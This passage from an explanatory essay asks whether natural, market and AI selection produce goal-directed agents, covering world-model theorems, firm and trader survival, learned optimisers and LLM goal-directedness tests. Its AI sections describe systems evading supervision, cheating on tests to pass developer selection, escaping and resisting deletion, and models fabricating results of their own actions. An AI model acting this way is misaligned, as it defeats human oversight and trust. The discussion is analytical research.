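Good performance under changing conditions can therefore require a particular internal structure, even in a bacterium. But that structure may be just one stored quantity, which is much less than a map of the surroundings.

### Memory for decisions not yet known

A system needs a richer model when it has to store information before it is clear what the information will be used for. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* uses this condition to repair the original theorem.

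Suppose a bird sees clues each morning about whether food is at place A or place B. On some mornings the clues make A 60% likely, and on others 90%. If the food is worth the same in both places, the bird only needs to remember that A is more likely. But suppose it later learns that food at B is worth three times as much as food at A. After a 60% morning, B is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average and A only 0.6, so the bird should go to B. After a 90% morning, B is worth 0.3 and A 0.9, so it should go to A. A bird that remembered both kinds of morning the same way would choose wrongly after one of them.

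Wentworth proves that a memory must store the full probability distribution, up to a change of coding, under four conditions:

- The system makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the system has to carry some of it from one stage to the next.
- Storage is costly, so the system keeps as little as it can without losing performance.
- The later information can present enough different decisions that any two distributions call for different choices in at least one of them.

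Without a limit on storage, the bird could remember every detail of the morning and work out the probabilities when it needed them. The storage limit serves the same purpose as the limit on the size of lookup tables, and it is realistic for animals because nerve tissue uses a lot of energy. Later theorems relax the optimality condition, which is unrealistic.

### Interventions and general goals

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider agents that still do well after interventions, which are changes to how some part of the world behaves. Suppose insects are usually under bark when the air is damp. The damp may drive them there, or cold nights may cause both the damp and the insects' move. Looking under bark when the air is damp works equally well in either case, until someone makes the air damp by watering the trees on a warm evening.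 The insects then go under the bark only if damp drives them there.

A bird that does well after such changes, whichever kind of wood it lives in, must respond to the watering differently in each, so an observer could learn from its behaviour what causes what. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret (the shortfall from the best achievable performance) across a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model, which becomes exact as regret goes to zero. The theorem requires a limit on worst-case regret.

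In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt replace a variety of interventions with a variety of goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates their theorem. It assumes that:

- the world has finitely many states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other;
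- the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes;
- the agent always sees the current state, and it never randomises;
- for every goal of depth n, meaning a goal that chains together up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

An observer can then estimate the probability of every transition just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a cell on the grid is icy, so that moving east from it works with probability 0.7. The observer gives the walker a goal that it can meet either by going north first and then succeeding at most k times in ten tries at the icy move, or by going south first and then succeeding more than k times in ten tries. The walker's first step indicates which result it treats as more likely.

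The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect walker therefore goes south when k is 6 or less and north when k is 7 or more, and the switch at 7 out of 10 reveals a probability near 0.7. Longer goals give a finer estimate. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

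For the icy cell and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.0065 at depth 10,001. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have precise information about each step.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because the two alternatives have chances of success that add up to 1, whatever k is. A walker that tosses a coin between north and south therefore succeeds half the time, which is always at least half the best possible rate, even though its choices do not depend on the ice. With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the extended theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.11 for the icy cell, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never randomises.

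Cifuentes also shows that it's enough for the agent to master goals made from only two different subgoals, rather than every goal of a given depth, so it can be much less general. A further extension covers agents that see only part of the world's state.

These theorems are much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, since they imply detailed knowledge of the world instead of just a function from states to actions. But the proofs use odd goals, such as crossing ice at most seven times out of ten, which an animal never needs to do. A forager could be excellent at everything its life required and still fail the theorem's condition on goals like this, in which case the theorem would imply nothing about what the forager knows.

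### Average regret and hidden states

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case performance requirement with an average one, so an agent may do badly on some tasks if it does well on most. Its results rest on a lemma about a single bet.

Suppose an agent chooses between two bets, L and R, which succeed with probabilities u_L and u_R. Let w be the probability that it chooses the worse one. If the better bet succeeds with probability 0.8 and the worse with 0.2, the agent's chance of success is 0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w, or 0.8 − 0.6w. Regret is the fraction of the best possible chance that it gives up, which is 0.6w/0.8, or 0.75w. In general,

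$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{|u_L-u_R|}{\max\{u_L,u_R\}}$$

If regret is 0.05, the agent chooses wrongly with probability 0.05/0.75, or about 7% of the time. The limit on mistakes is much looser when the bets are closer together:

| Chances of success | Regret if always wrong | Wrong choices allowed by a regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.75 | 7% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.33 | 15% |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.04 | 100% |

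Low regret therefore forces an agent to know which bet is better only when the difference is large. Nayebi applies the lemma to goals like those for the icy cell and recovers the world's transition probabilities from an agent that may randomise and has low regret on average. If we set the cut-off for a clear bet at 0.8 against 0.2, the average error in the estimates is at most about

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{0.75}$$

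where n is the number of attempts in each goal and δ̄ is the average regret. With a regret of 0.05 and 10,000 attempts, this comes to 0.02 + 0.067, or about 0.09. Still longer goals shrink only the first term. In the worst-case theorems, by contrast, the error goes to zero as goals get longer even if the agent is imperfect. The difference makes sense, because an agent with low average regret may know nothing at all about a small part of its world. This is a more realistic description of an animal.

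Nayebi's other main results cover agents that can't see the whole state of the world and so may need memory. The evolved maze creatures, for example, saw a signal in one doorway and had to use it at the next wall. Suppose two histories end with the same view of a wall, but the bet "the next door is to the right" succeeds with probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. A creature with the same memory after both histories must bet the same way each time. However it bets, it is wrong half the time on average, so its regret is 0.375. If its average regret over many such pairs of histories is 0.05, it can confuse the two histories in at most 0.05/0.375, or about 13%, of the pairs. The theorem gives a general reason why those creatures had to evolve at least one bit of memory to do well.

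How much the memory has to hold depends on the bets. In an even bet between A and B, the bird with its morning clues should choose A whether A is 60% or 90% likely. Nayebi proves that perfect performance on even bets doesn't generally reveal the probabilities an agent uses. An observer can recover them by letting the agent choose between betting on A and entering a lottery with a known chance of success. With ten lotteries whose chances run from 5% to 95% in steps of 10, a perfect bettor prefers A to six of them after a 60% morning and to nine after a 90% morning. Varying the value of the food at B reveals the probabilities in the same way.

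Nayebi shows that success at goals of the kind used in these theorems can require an agent to know what an action would lead to, but not, in general, what a different action would have led to on the same occasion. Suppose a lamp has two buttons and lights half the time whichever one you press. A hidden coin toss might decide whether the lamp lights regardless of the button, or it might decide which button works this time. If you press the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit it in the first case but not in the second. Both cases give the same probabilities for every action, so success with the lamp never requires an agent to know whether the other button would have worked.

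Nayebi also draws some bolder conclusions. If the right answer to the same question differs between two regimes, such as summer and winter, an agent that does well must keep track of which regime it is in. Nayebi compares this kind of variable to an emotion or a bodily drive, because it can influence behaviour across many tasks. The comparison seems reasonable if it concerns only function, which is all Nayebi claims. The case for "informational modularity" is weaker. If tasks come in separate groups, the theorem shows that memory must preserve the distinctions each group requires, but a single memory without separate parts could preserve them all.

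A final result is that if two agents do well on the same tasks and store nothing unnecessary, their memories must divide up the past in the same way, though the labels may differ. This suggests that separately evolved brains facing the same problems may draw the same distinctions, but it doesn't show whether their nerve cells work alike.

### From world models to goals

The world-model theorems still don't settle the agent structure problem, because the giant lookup table satisfies them. The table has a row for every combination of goal and history, each giving the best action. An observer could query it about the icy cell and recover the probability of 0.7, just as with the walker. When Richens and colleagues say that a general agent "contains" a world model, they mean that someone can extract the information from its choices. The agent need not have a separate component that it consults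 when it plans. Showing that it has one would also require a limit on the agent's size, which these theorems don't impose.

The theorems also concern agents that receive their goals from outside. The observer tells the walker what to achieve, and the conclusion is about what the walker knows, not what it wants. A system could follow every instruction well without having a goal that lasts from one instruction to the next. Most animals are closer to having a few lasting goals that nobody gives them.

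A system with a single fixed goal may need very little information about its environment. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Altair, 2026) addresses this case. In the 100-cell grid, a complete policy for one goal takes 200 bits. If each of the four moves from each cell might lead to any of the 100 cells, a complete map takes about 2,660 bits, so even a perfect policy carries less than 8% of the information in the map. An agent needs most of the map only if it has to reach many different places.

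*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents with many goals may not need a uniformly accurate model, as long as they are accurate about the transitions that decide whether they succeed. A salmon, for example, has to recognise its own stream at each fork in the river but doesn't need to know about most of the water in between.

As Nayebi observes, no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Plankton that track light, for example, never needed to tell the sun from a lamp. The theorems therefore do not predict where an organism's model will fail in new surroundings.

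The theorems are also hard to apply to natural selection because they measure an agent against the best possible agent, while selection depends on how well it does against its rivals. Suppose every animal in a population has a regret of 0.45 on bets with chances of 0.8 and 0.2. A mutant with a regret of 0.4 would spread, even though it chooses wrongly 53% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Competition has to push regret much lower than this before the theorems imply anything about what the animals know.

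A theorem about what good performance requires doesn't show that selection can reach low regret. Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of network on the same falling-block task, and better performance went with richer internal representations in only one kind. The theorem applies equally to both, so we can't use it to predict which will evolve a useful model.

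## Selection among firms, traders and trained AI systems

Firms in a market also compete against each other rather than against the best possible performance. Economists have argued since 1950 about whether this competition makes firms behave as if they were maximising profits. Firms have no genes, so this debate is a test of how much of the case for agency depends on selection itself and how much on biology.

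### Whether surviving firms maximise profits

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists drop the assumption that firms maximise profits. No firm knows the future, so no plan can guarantee the largest profit, but an economist can still predict which firms will last. In one of Alchian's examples, travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road it is can predict where the cars will be the next day, even though no driver chose it for the petrol. Alchian argued that the prediction doesn't require firms to plan, though he didn't deny that they do, or that they copy successful rivals.

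Alchian argued that firms survive if they make a profit, even if they could have made a larger one. In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that a business that doesn't behave like a profit maximiser tends to lose resources, and that natural selection therefore supports the assumption that firms maximise profit. Suppose one firm earns 8% a year on its capital, the highest return possible, and its competitors earn 5%. All of them meet Alchian's condition for survival. Friedman's conclusion holds only if the 8% firm expands and pushes prices down until the others make losses.

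From 1964 onwards, the economist Sidney Winter examined the conditions under which selection would favor profitable firms. Profitable firms have to reinvest. If two firms start out the same size and reinvest all their profits, one that earns 8% a year on its capital will be about four times as large after 50 years as one that earns 5%. But if the owners of the more profitable firm take out half its profits, it grows by only 4% a year and falls behind. Firms also have to keep the habits that made them profitable, since otherwise the firms that grow may no longer be using the methods that earned the profits.

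Winter's most important objection is that selection tests habits only in conditions that have occurred. A firm that always charges 10% above cost may happen to charge the best price for decades. If a new competitor then makes customers more sensitive to price, the firm may go on adding its 10%, whereas a profit-maximising firm would cut its price. Economists assume that firms maximise profit mainly to predict how they respond to such changes, but past survival is weakest as evidence for those predictions.

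The assumption does hold in some models. In 1982 Winter and Richard Nelson analysed a market with fixed prices where all firms have the same technology, and found that in the long run firms behave as if they were maximising profits. Dutta and Radner (1999) showed in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that the result changes when firms have to raise money from investors. In their model, an entrepreneur attracts investors by offering dividends that depend on the firm's uncertain earnings.

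Maximising can make a firm fail, as a simplified case shows. Each year a firm gains 1 unit of cash with probability 0.6 or loses 1 with probability 0.4, and it fails when its cash runs out. Holding more cash makes failure less likely, but investors prefer dividends now to dividends later, so a firm that maximises the value of its dividends will hold cash up to some limit and pay out the rest. If the limit is 5 units, five losses in a row will always ruin it. The chance of this in any given five years is about 1%, so the firm is sure to fail eventually. If it starts with 5 units, it lasts 74 years on average.

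A firm that starts with 5 units and never pays a dividend has an 87% chance of never failing. Nobody would invest in it, but a firm that pays dividends also has a chance of lasting forever if it pays out less than it earns on average. Dutta and Radner prove that a firm that maximises the expected sum of its discounted dividends is sure to fail eventually. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, practically all the firms that survive for a very long time will not have maximised that sum.

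"A very long time" could be longer than any market has existed. If the firm in the example held up to 10 units instead of 5, it would last about 800 years on average. The result still shows that survival doesn't imply maximisation, because the policy that is best for a firm's owners differs from the one that keeps the firm in business.

Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, found another exception when firms are large enough to affect prices. Suppose two firms sell spring water that costs nothing to produce, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one of them sells 5 units, the price drops to 3. That firm now earns 15, but its rival earns only 12. If the less profitable firm is more likely to go out of business, the firm that gave up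 some profit to hurt its rival has improved its chances of surviving. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful". It wouldn't work among thousands of small firms, because none of them could affect the price.

### Which traders keep their wealth

The same question is easier to answer for traders, because their wealth measures their success exactly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and in each round traders divide all their wealth between a bet on heads and a bet on tails. One trader always splits it 60/40 and another always splits it 50/50. Everyone faces the same odds, so when the coin lands heads, the first trader's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it lands tails, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of this ratio per round is

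$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.020$$

If both traders start with the same amount, the 60/40 trader ends a typical run of 200 rounds, with 120 heads and 80 tails, about 56 times as rich as the 50/50 trader. But the 50/50 trader has about a 9% chance of being ahead by luck after 200 rounds. In that case, an imitator who copied the richer trader would copy the worse rule.

The 60/40 trader doesn't need a goal or any information about the coin, since a one-line computer program that always splits its wealth 60/40 would do equally well. An observer could describe this program as maximising its expected log wealth, but "it bets 60/40" is shorter and predicts just as much. The two descriptions would give different predictions only if the coin changed. If the coin began to land heads 40% of the time after round 100, the program would typically lose its entire lead over the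 50/50 trader in about 33 rounds. A trader who kept track of recent tosses could adjust, so markets favour flexibility under much the same conditions as natural selection does.

A trader who maximised expected wealth would do very badly. At even odds, where a winning bet pays twice the stake, putting everything on heads multiplies wealth by 1.2 per round on average, compared with 1.04 for the 60/40 split. But the first tails leaves the trader with nothing, and the chance of lasting ten rounds is 0.6%. As with Robson's squirrels, the rule with the highest long-run growth rate survives over many rounds.

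The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that the fittest trader in a market may be irrational, even when rational traders compete there. For example, suppose two traders bet on the coin at even odds. One knows the true chance of heads but dislikes risk, and so might split the bet 55/45 between heads and tails. The other wrongly thinks the chance of heads is 62%, and might split it 62/38. After a typical 200 rounds, the mistaken trader has more than twice as much money, because 62/38 is closer to the ideal split.

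In this example, traders differ only in how they bet. Real traders also decide how much to spend and how much to keep invested, and this changes the result. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000 and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied "complete" markets, where people can bet on every possible event. Survival there depends only on patience and beliefs, and attitudes to risk drop out. If the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, a trader eventually vanishes when somebody else has a higher value of

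$$\ln\beta - I$$

Here β is the value a trader puts on consumption in the next round compared with this one, and I measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. This error is 0.020, as calculated above, for a trader who thinks the coin is fair, and zero for one who knows the true odds. Among equally patient traders, the one with accurate beliefs takes over. But if the mistaken trader has a β of 0.97 and the accurate one 0.95, the mistaken one narrowly wins, because greater patience makes up for the error.

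Blume and Easley also consider traders who learn the odds by Bayes' rule. If the true odds are among the possibilities they all consider, traders with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better. A trader who estimates only the chance of heads will eventually drive out one who also checks whether each toss depends on the one before. Both learn the truth, but the second falls behind while learning the extra quantity. Blume and Easley later showed that the survival conditions in this research are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still vanish.

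Markets are incomplete when people can't bet on everything they disagree about. Suppose two farmers can only eat their grain or plant it, and can't insure against drought. The first correctly expects a drought every ten years and plants half of each harvest. The second wrongly expects one every three years and plants 60% to be safe. Whatever the weather, the second farmer's harvest grows by a factor of 1.2 each year relative to the first's, so after 20 years it is about 38 times as large. If they could trade drought insurance, the second farmer would overpay for it and gradually lose grain to the first.

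Attitudes to risk matter here too, because a less cautious farmer with the same mistaken belief might see little point in planting and so eat more now. Blume and Easley conclude that selection for accurate beliefs can fail in incomplete markets. Real markets are incomplete because nobody can insure against everything, so a trader's survival is weaker evidence that the trader's beliefs are accurate, and even accurate beliefs are not evidence of a goal.

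### Three ways to select an AI system

AI systems go through several processes that people call selection, and these differ a lot:

- Parameter search: a neural network's behaviour depends on up to billions of adjustable numbers. Training measures the network's errors on examples, calculates how to change each number to reduce them, and makes a small change in that direction, many times over.
- Choice by developers and customers: a company trains or tests several versions and releases some of them. Customers then choose among the products of different companies, and developers build on the successful ones.
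- Copying by the systems themselves: a program makes copies of itself that vary, and the copies compete for computing time or money.

Parameter search usually changes a single network, so networks don't compete with each other at this stage. It resembles natural selection in keeping changes that improve a score, but it can calculate which direction leads to improvement, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. Developers can also plan ahead and try a large redesign. Selection could operate without people deciding what counts as success only if the systems copied themselves.

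### Whether training produces internal optimisers

The best-known argument that parameter search could produce a system with its own goals appeared in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly by an objective represented inside it. Most networks that do well in training need not be optimisers, since they could rely on learned rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training is more likely to find an optimiser under certain conditions:

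- The task is so varied that no manageable set of rules covers it, and searching at the time of the decision works better.
- Training favours simple solutions. A search procedure can be short even when the behaviour it produces is complicated.
- The network is large enough to contain a search procedure, and small improvements lead to one step by step.
- The designers haven't already built a search procedure into the system. A program that comes with one for exploring possible moves has less need to learn its own.

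A penalty on computing time works against optimisers, because searching is slow. The conditions that favour optimisers resemble those that favour values over lists of reflexes in animals. These claims about optimisers were predictions about future systems, and there was little evidence for them at the time.

The argument also covered what such a system would search for. Training changes a network only through its performance, so it doesn't select against an internal objective that coincides with the intended one during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a similar mismatch can arise in practice. They trained a network on a video game where the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end. This shows that training can leave the goal ambiguous, though the network might have been following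 a reflex such as "keep going right" rather than searching for anything.

Researchers have since found planning inside some networks. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network with no built-in planner that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They could read the network's planned routes for the boxes from its internal activity, and when they altered this activity, its moves changed to match. The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that a language model writing a rhyming couplet picked candidate rhymes for the second line before starting to write it.

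The Sokoban network is close to what Hubinger and colleagues described, since it forms plans and improves them before acting. But the game's one objective never changes, so the network could have its preference for covered squares built into its wiring, like the evolved creatures that caught small blocks. The language model's plan for a rhyme lasts one line. Both results show that parameter search can find planning when planning helps, but not that the search tends to produce a goal that a system keeps from one task to the next.

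### How fully language models pursue a given goal

A language model receives most of its goals in a prompt, so one can ask how hard it tries to reach them. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues try to separate effort from ability. A model that fails because it can't do something may still be fully goal-directed. They define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

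In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has an error of about 10%. To find out how good the model is at measuring, they separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured that carefully every time. The model would score 0.75 if its actual towers averaged 16.5 cm, compared with 15 cm for random towers and 17 cm for the simulated ones.

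In tests in March and April 2025, most of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

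Encouraging one model to "really go for it" improved its performance but didn't close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks and mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score measures a stable trait, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks.

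Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may have goals besides the one in the prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish tasks quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. A low score could therefore mean that the model pursues the prompt's goal halfheartedly, or that it is balancing that goal against others from its training. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions. Newer systems might score very differently.

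In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues study a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This suggests that the model responded to the problem rather than to familiar layouts.

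The model also handled intermediate goals well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This is a little like Adams's rats, which after long training kept pressing the lever even though they had learned to dislike the food. The cases differ in that the key had only become useless to the model.

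To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained small classifiers to reconstruct the map from its internal activity. The best classifier got around 70% of the cells right. It usually located the model's position and the goal to within a couple of squares, but was worse at finding the walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers took this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. I think this is plausible, but two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some mistakes would look optimal even on a badly reconstructed map.

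The evidence that these representations steer the model is weaker. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a map where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's choices only when it was done in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. So the model contains information about where the goal is, but nobody has yet isolated a state that guides it there, as an internal goal representation would have to.

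### Natural selection or domestication

People's choices may shape AI systems as much as the details of training do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among companies and among armies amounts to natural selection and will produce selfish AI systems. He says these systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because different users want different things. New versions will resemble old ones, because developers reuse designs, data and sometimes the systems themselves. And some versions will spread more than others, as some web browsers did.

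Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system's information spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The second system has every option the first has, and a few more. Hendrycks expects it to earn more on average, so he expects other companies to copy it or lose business. The same pressure would lead companies to remove human supervision that slows their systems down. Once AI systems design their successors, a generation could also take minutes instead of decades.

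Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and argue that AI systems have so far been domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and copied itself.

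One objection to Hendrycks is that he changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the broad sense, which includes breeding, to establish that selection will occur, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. AI development also differs from the standard biological case because engineers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, which mixes lines of descent, and can replace a whole design at once. I think the objection defeats any direct inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness.

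The objection is weaker against Hendrycks's point that a product may spread merely by seeming useful. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a system, 20 of which cheat in ways that raise their scores. The developer catches and discards 15 of the cheating versions, then keeps the 10 highest scorers among the rest. If those 10 include the 5 undetected cheating versions, the share that cheat has risen from 20% to 50%, even though the developer controlled reproduction throughout and was trying to select for honesty.

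Boudry and Friederich partly answer this by saying that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. They also argue that a system that deliberately deceives its selectors must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. They are right about deliberate deception, but a system that cheats without intending to deceive can spread just as well, as the cuckoo chick shows. It would take a further argument to show that cheating on tests leads to a desire for power.

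In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They think comparing AI systems to farm animals is too reassuring. Their main objection, according to Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect people's ability to control the animals. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could erode the advantage that keeps people in control.

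Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so it is a poor guide to systems with access to computers and money. They also point out that many people now copy and modify AI systems whose parameters are public, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry has a better answer to this objection: most crops and breeds were also produced by thousands of independent farmers, who had varied and conflicting preferences.

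Both sides agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to copy themselves. Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, provides evidence of what such copying might produce. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of parasites, although nobody had selected for either. The two sides disagree about how close current methods come to self-copying. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding programs repeatedly rewrite themselves and an archive stores promising versions. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which versions reproduce.

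If such systems did escape, attempts to delete them could favour the ones hardest to delete, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like that between computer viruses and antivirus software. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat.

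This doesn't explain how anyone would know that breeding had turned into something else. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Control over reproduction also comes in degrees. A developer might approve every release while an AI system writes the code, designs the tests and recommends which version to keep.

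## How the answer depends on what counts as selection

Dog breeding, natural selection and competition among firms all act on things that multiply or grow. Some biologists and philosophers use "selection" more broadly, for any process in which some things last and others don't, such as weathering. Granite contains about twice as much feldspar as quartz, but the sand on an old beach is often almost pure quartz, because weathering turns feldspar into clay and hardly affects quartz. If the sand is 95% quartz and 5% feldspar, the ratio of quartz to feldspar has risen from 1:2 to 19:1, so quartz was 38 times as likely to survive as feldspar.

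If selection just means that durable things outlast fragile ones, with no copying involved, it gives us more reason to expect crystals than agents. Weathering, for example, favours hard, chemically stable materials such as quartz, which last without adjusting to anything. The oldest known pieces of the Earth's crust are zircon crystals about 4.4 billion years old, far older than any living organism.

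### The case for counting persistence

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argued in 2008 that fitness is about how long lineages persist, and that reproduction is only one way to persist. One of his examples was the quaking aspen, a tree that sends up new stems from its roots. A single aspen clone in Utah has about 47,000 genetically identical stems. It seems arbitrary whether we count a new stem as an offspring or as a new part of the same tree, but some clones clearly outlast others because of how they grow.

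Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, extends the argument to clades. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so it can't reproduce, but it can survive when other clades die out. Doolittle compares clades to clones of bacteria in a vessel that keeps them growing at a constant density. Suppose a mutation makes a cell's descendants differ in the temperature they grow best at. This is bad for most of them while the temperature is constant, but if the temperature fluctuates, the varied clone will outlast uniform ones. Doolittle would add differences in persistence to Lewontin's conditions and count an entity's resemblance to its own earlier self as a form of inheritance.

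Much of this debate concerns the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's proposal that life keeps the Earth habitable by regulating its environment. Critics objected that the Earth has no offspring and so can't have evolved to regulate anything. Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, responds with three conditions for selection that don't include reproduction: a population of things that vary, differences that make some variants more common over time, and enough continuity for the things to keep their properties. Sand meets all three. Lenton doesn't mind whether this is called natural selection and is interested only in what it can explain.

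Godfrey-Smith has argued for a narrower use of the word "selection". In 2009 he called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", and in 2012 he wrote that units of selection must be connected as parents and offspring. He added that having too many parents amounts to having none. If a pond's species arrive from a hundred other ponds, the new community needn't resemble any one of them. Lenton replies that mathematics or evidence should settle how many parents are too many. In one model he describes, microbes drift between connected flasks. Communities that improve their surroundings become denser and so spread to other flasks, although no community moves as a whole.

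Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, take a middle position, accepting that persistence alone can be real selection, but only in a population. They use an example from Sober to show what such selection explains. If a school class admits only children who pass a difficult music exam, the exam explains why the class is full of good musicians, but not why any particular child plays well. Similarly, a persistence filter could explain why most surviving systems are agents without explaining how any of them became one.

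### What one round of filtering can do

Suppose one system in a billion is agentic, and agentic systems survive some hazard a thousand times as often as the rest. After one round of selection, about one survivor in a million is agentic. Agents are still rare despite their large advantage because they were so rare to begin with.

Without copying, agents' share of the population rises only because nearly everything else disappears. Suppose a trillion systems include a thousand agents, and that in each round every agent survives but only one in a thousand of the others does. Each round multiplies the ratio of agents to other systems by a thousand, so agents make up half of the survivors after three rounds and 99.9% after four, but there are still only a thousand of them. If the survivors could copy themselves and refill the population after every round, there would be 500 billion agents after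 the third.

Copying alone still can't create an agent where there was none. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that, without replication and new mutations, selection can only sort existing variation, which can only shrink. Suppose a control system needs 30 parts, and a randomly assembled system has each part independently with a probability of 1/10. About one system in 10³⁰ would have all 30 parts, so a trillion systems would almost certainly not include one.

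Heredity and new variation remove this limit. Suppose all trillion systems start with none of the parts, one copy in a million gains a further part, and each part doubles the number of copies a system leaves. A new part then spreads from a millionth of the population to half of it in about 20 generations. Even if the parts spread one at a time, all 30 would accumulate in about 600 generations. As Godfrey-Smith pointed out in his 2009 book, selection therefore helps to explain where new designs come from as well as why they spread. By making systems with ten parts common, it greatly increases the number of chances for an eleventh to appear.

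Individuals can change without copying, as Doolittle's non-reproducing entities can, but copying still matters here because without it a useful change in one individual does nothing for the others. Suppose each individual in a population that never reproduces has the same one-in-a-million chance of gaining a part in each period. An individual that survived long enough would need 30 million periods on average to collect all 30 parts, and even the luckiest of a trillion would need about 6 million.

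The figure of 600 generations also depends on every part being useful by itself. If only the complete set helped, selection would not favor partial sets, and cumulative selection would do hardly better than the filter.

### One system trying many arrangements

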